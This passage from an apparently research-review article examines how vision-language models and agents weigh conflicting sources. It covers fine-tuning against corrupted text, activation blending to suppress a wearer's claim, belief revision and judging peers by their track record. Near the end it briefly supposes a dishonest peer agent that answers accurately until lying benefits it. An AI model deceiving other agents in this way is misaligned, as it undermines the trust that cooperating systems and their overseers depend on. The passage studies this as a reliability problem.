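| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 84 | 87 | 83 | 37 | 7 |

The difference between LLaVA-NeXT-7B's preference for matching text and its preference for corrupted text grew from about 1 point to 40, which is the best evidence that a remedy can help a model tell the two apart. The preference for matching text mostly reflects questions on which the model misread the picture, so the model still followed the text in most of the cases where the text could correct it.

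However, it did so less often than before, so part of the change is a general shift away from text. This shift made matching text less helpful. Matching text raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy over the picture alone by 13 points before fine-tuning and by 10 afterwards. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the gain fell from 7 points to 3.

Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with corrupted text rose by 32 points after fine-tuning. Its ratios seem to show an even clearer improvement, because its preference for matching text rose while its preference for corrupted text fell, but they are weaker evidence. The original ratios probably left out many answers that matched neither source exactly. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer in the expected form, which would change the ratios without any change in trust.

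The models could not look up whether a text was true, so they may have learned to rely on it mainly when the picture was unclear, as an ideal observer would. The training could not have taught them to recognise a misleading picture, because whenever there was a picture, the correct answer agreed with it.

When Deng and colleagues left out the text-only examples but kept the total number of examples the same, the fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B tended to reject text indiscriminately. A test with only false text would have made this look like a success. With more training examples, preference for corrupted text fell from 58 to 25 per cent, while preference for matching text stayed fairly steady.

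The benefit carried over unevenly to material the models had not trained on. The next table gives accuracy, in per cent, averaged over matching, corrupted and irrelevant text.

| Material | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | Qwen2-VL-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 51 | 56 | 81 | 89 |
| Visual maths problems | 41 | 42 | 54 | 57 |
| Phishing screenshots | 46 | 72 | 82 | 89 |

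Deng and colleagues attribute the small gains on maths to maths questions being less similar to the training questions. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's large gain on phishing pages is encouraging for agents, but the task was to identify a brand, which has a single answer and doesn't require the model to act.

### Suppressing the claim inside the model

In the smartwatch study, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of the wearer's claim by changing the model's internal state as it answered. Their method, Geometric Authority Calibration, runs the model twice, once with the sensor data and the wearer's claim, and once with only the question and the answer options. In the layers where the claim has the most influence, it then replaces the first run's activations with a blend of the activations from both runs. A coefficient sets the proportions, and a lower value suppresses the claim more strongly.

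Setting the coefficient to 0.1 raised accuracy on the activity items from 0–1.6 per cent to 21.9–27.5 per cent in the two models tested. Asking the models to reason step by step had raised it only to 4–13 per cent. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the remedy brought the models to about chance.

The design probably explains why. The second run contains neither the claim nor the sensor data, so blending it in weakens both. Two other results support this explanation:

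- Llama-3.1-8B scored between 21.9 and 25.0 per cent on all four datasets, including the health items with their plainly labelled readings.
- When the models had only the sensor data and no claim to resist, the method lowered their accuracy from between 28.6 and 40.5 per cent to between 23.0 and 29.0 per cent.

The method stops the models from following the wearer but leaves them close to guessing, so it seems neither to improve discernment nor to shift trust to the sensors. A second run that left out only the claim and kept the sensor data would be a better target for the blend, but it could hardly help a model that can't interpret the data. Zhang and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It adds 40 to 56 milliseconds per answer, an increase of about 90 per cent, though developers could avoid most of the delay by storing the second run's activations. It also requires access to the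 model's internals, which rules out most proprietary models.

For motion data, making the observation readable to the model is probably the more useful remedy. Zhang and colleagues point to HMotionGPT, a model that converts raw motion signals directly into the representations a language model uses for words. They didn't test it with conflicting claims.

They also argue that neither source should always take priority. A heart-rate sensor may deserve priority for detecting an irregular heartbeat, while the wearer's own report is the better guide to pain, fatigue or how hard an exercise feels. They therefore want developers to set the priority for each application and test whether the model follows it.

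### Revising beliefs and judging peers

Remedies for belief inertia address how an agent uses the results of its own actions. Wang, Leong and colleagues have the agent state what it expects an action to do, compare the result with that expectation, and write out a revised belief before it acts again. This makes it harder for the agent to overlook an observation that contradicts its belief. However, the simulator's descriptions in ALFWorld are reliable, so an agent that accepted every new observation would do well there. Success in ALFWorld therefore can't show whether the agent would question a faulty observation. Researchers could test this by occasionally inserting a false description and checking whether the agent looks again before revising its belief.

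*Epistemic Context Learning*, a paper from January 2026, addresses the choice between sources more directly by training agents to discern which peers to trust from their record. The agent sees how its peers answered earlier questions, estimates how reliable each one is, and uses those estimates to decide whose answer to accept. This training also addresses the failure that Zhang, Jiang and Lu found in models that could identify the observer with the better record but ignored the record when deciding whom to believe.

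Past accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether an agent should trust a peer. A peer that has been right about arithmetic may have no information about what is on a screen, and a dishonest peer could answer accurately until it had something to gain by lying. Choosing which peer to trust is a different problem from deciding when to trust a reliable peer over the agent's own observations. For that decision, the agent would also need a record of how accurate its observations had been, such as how often its screenshots had been out of date or it had misread small labels.
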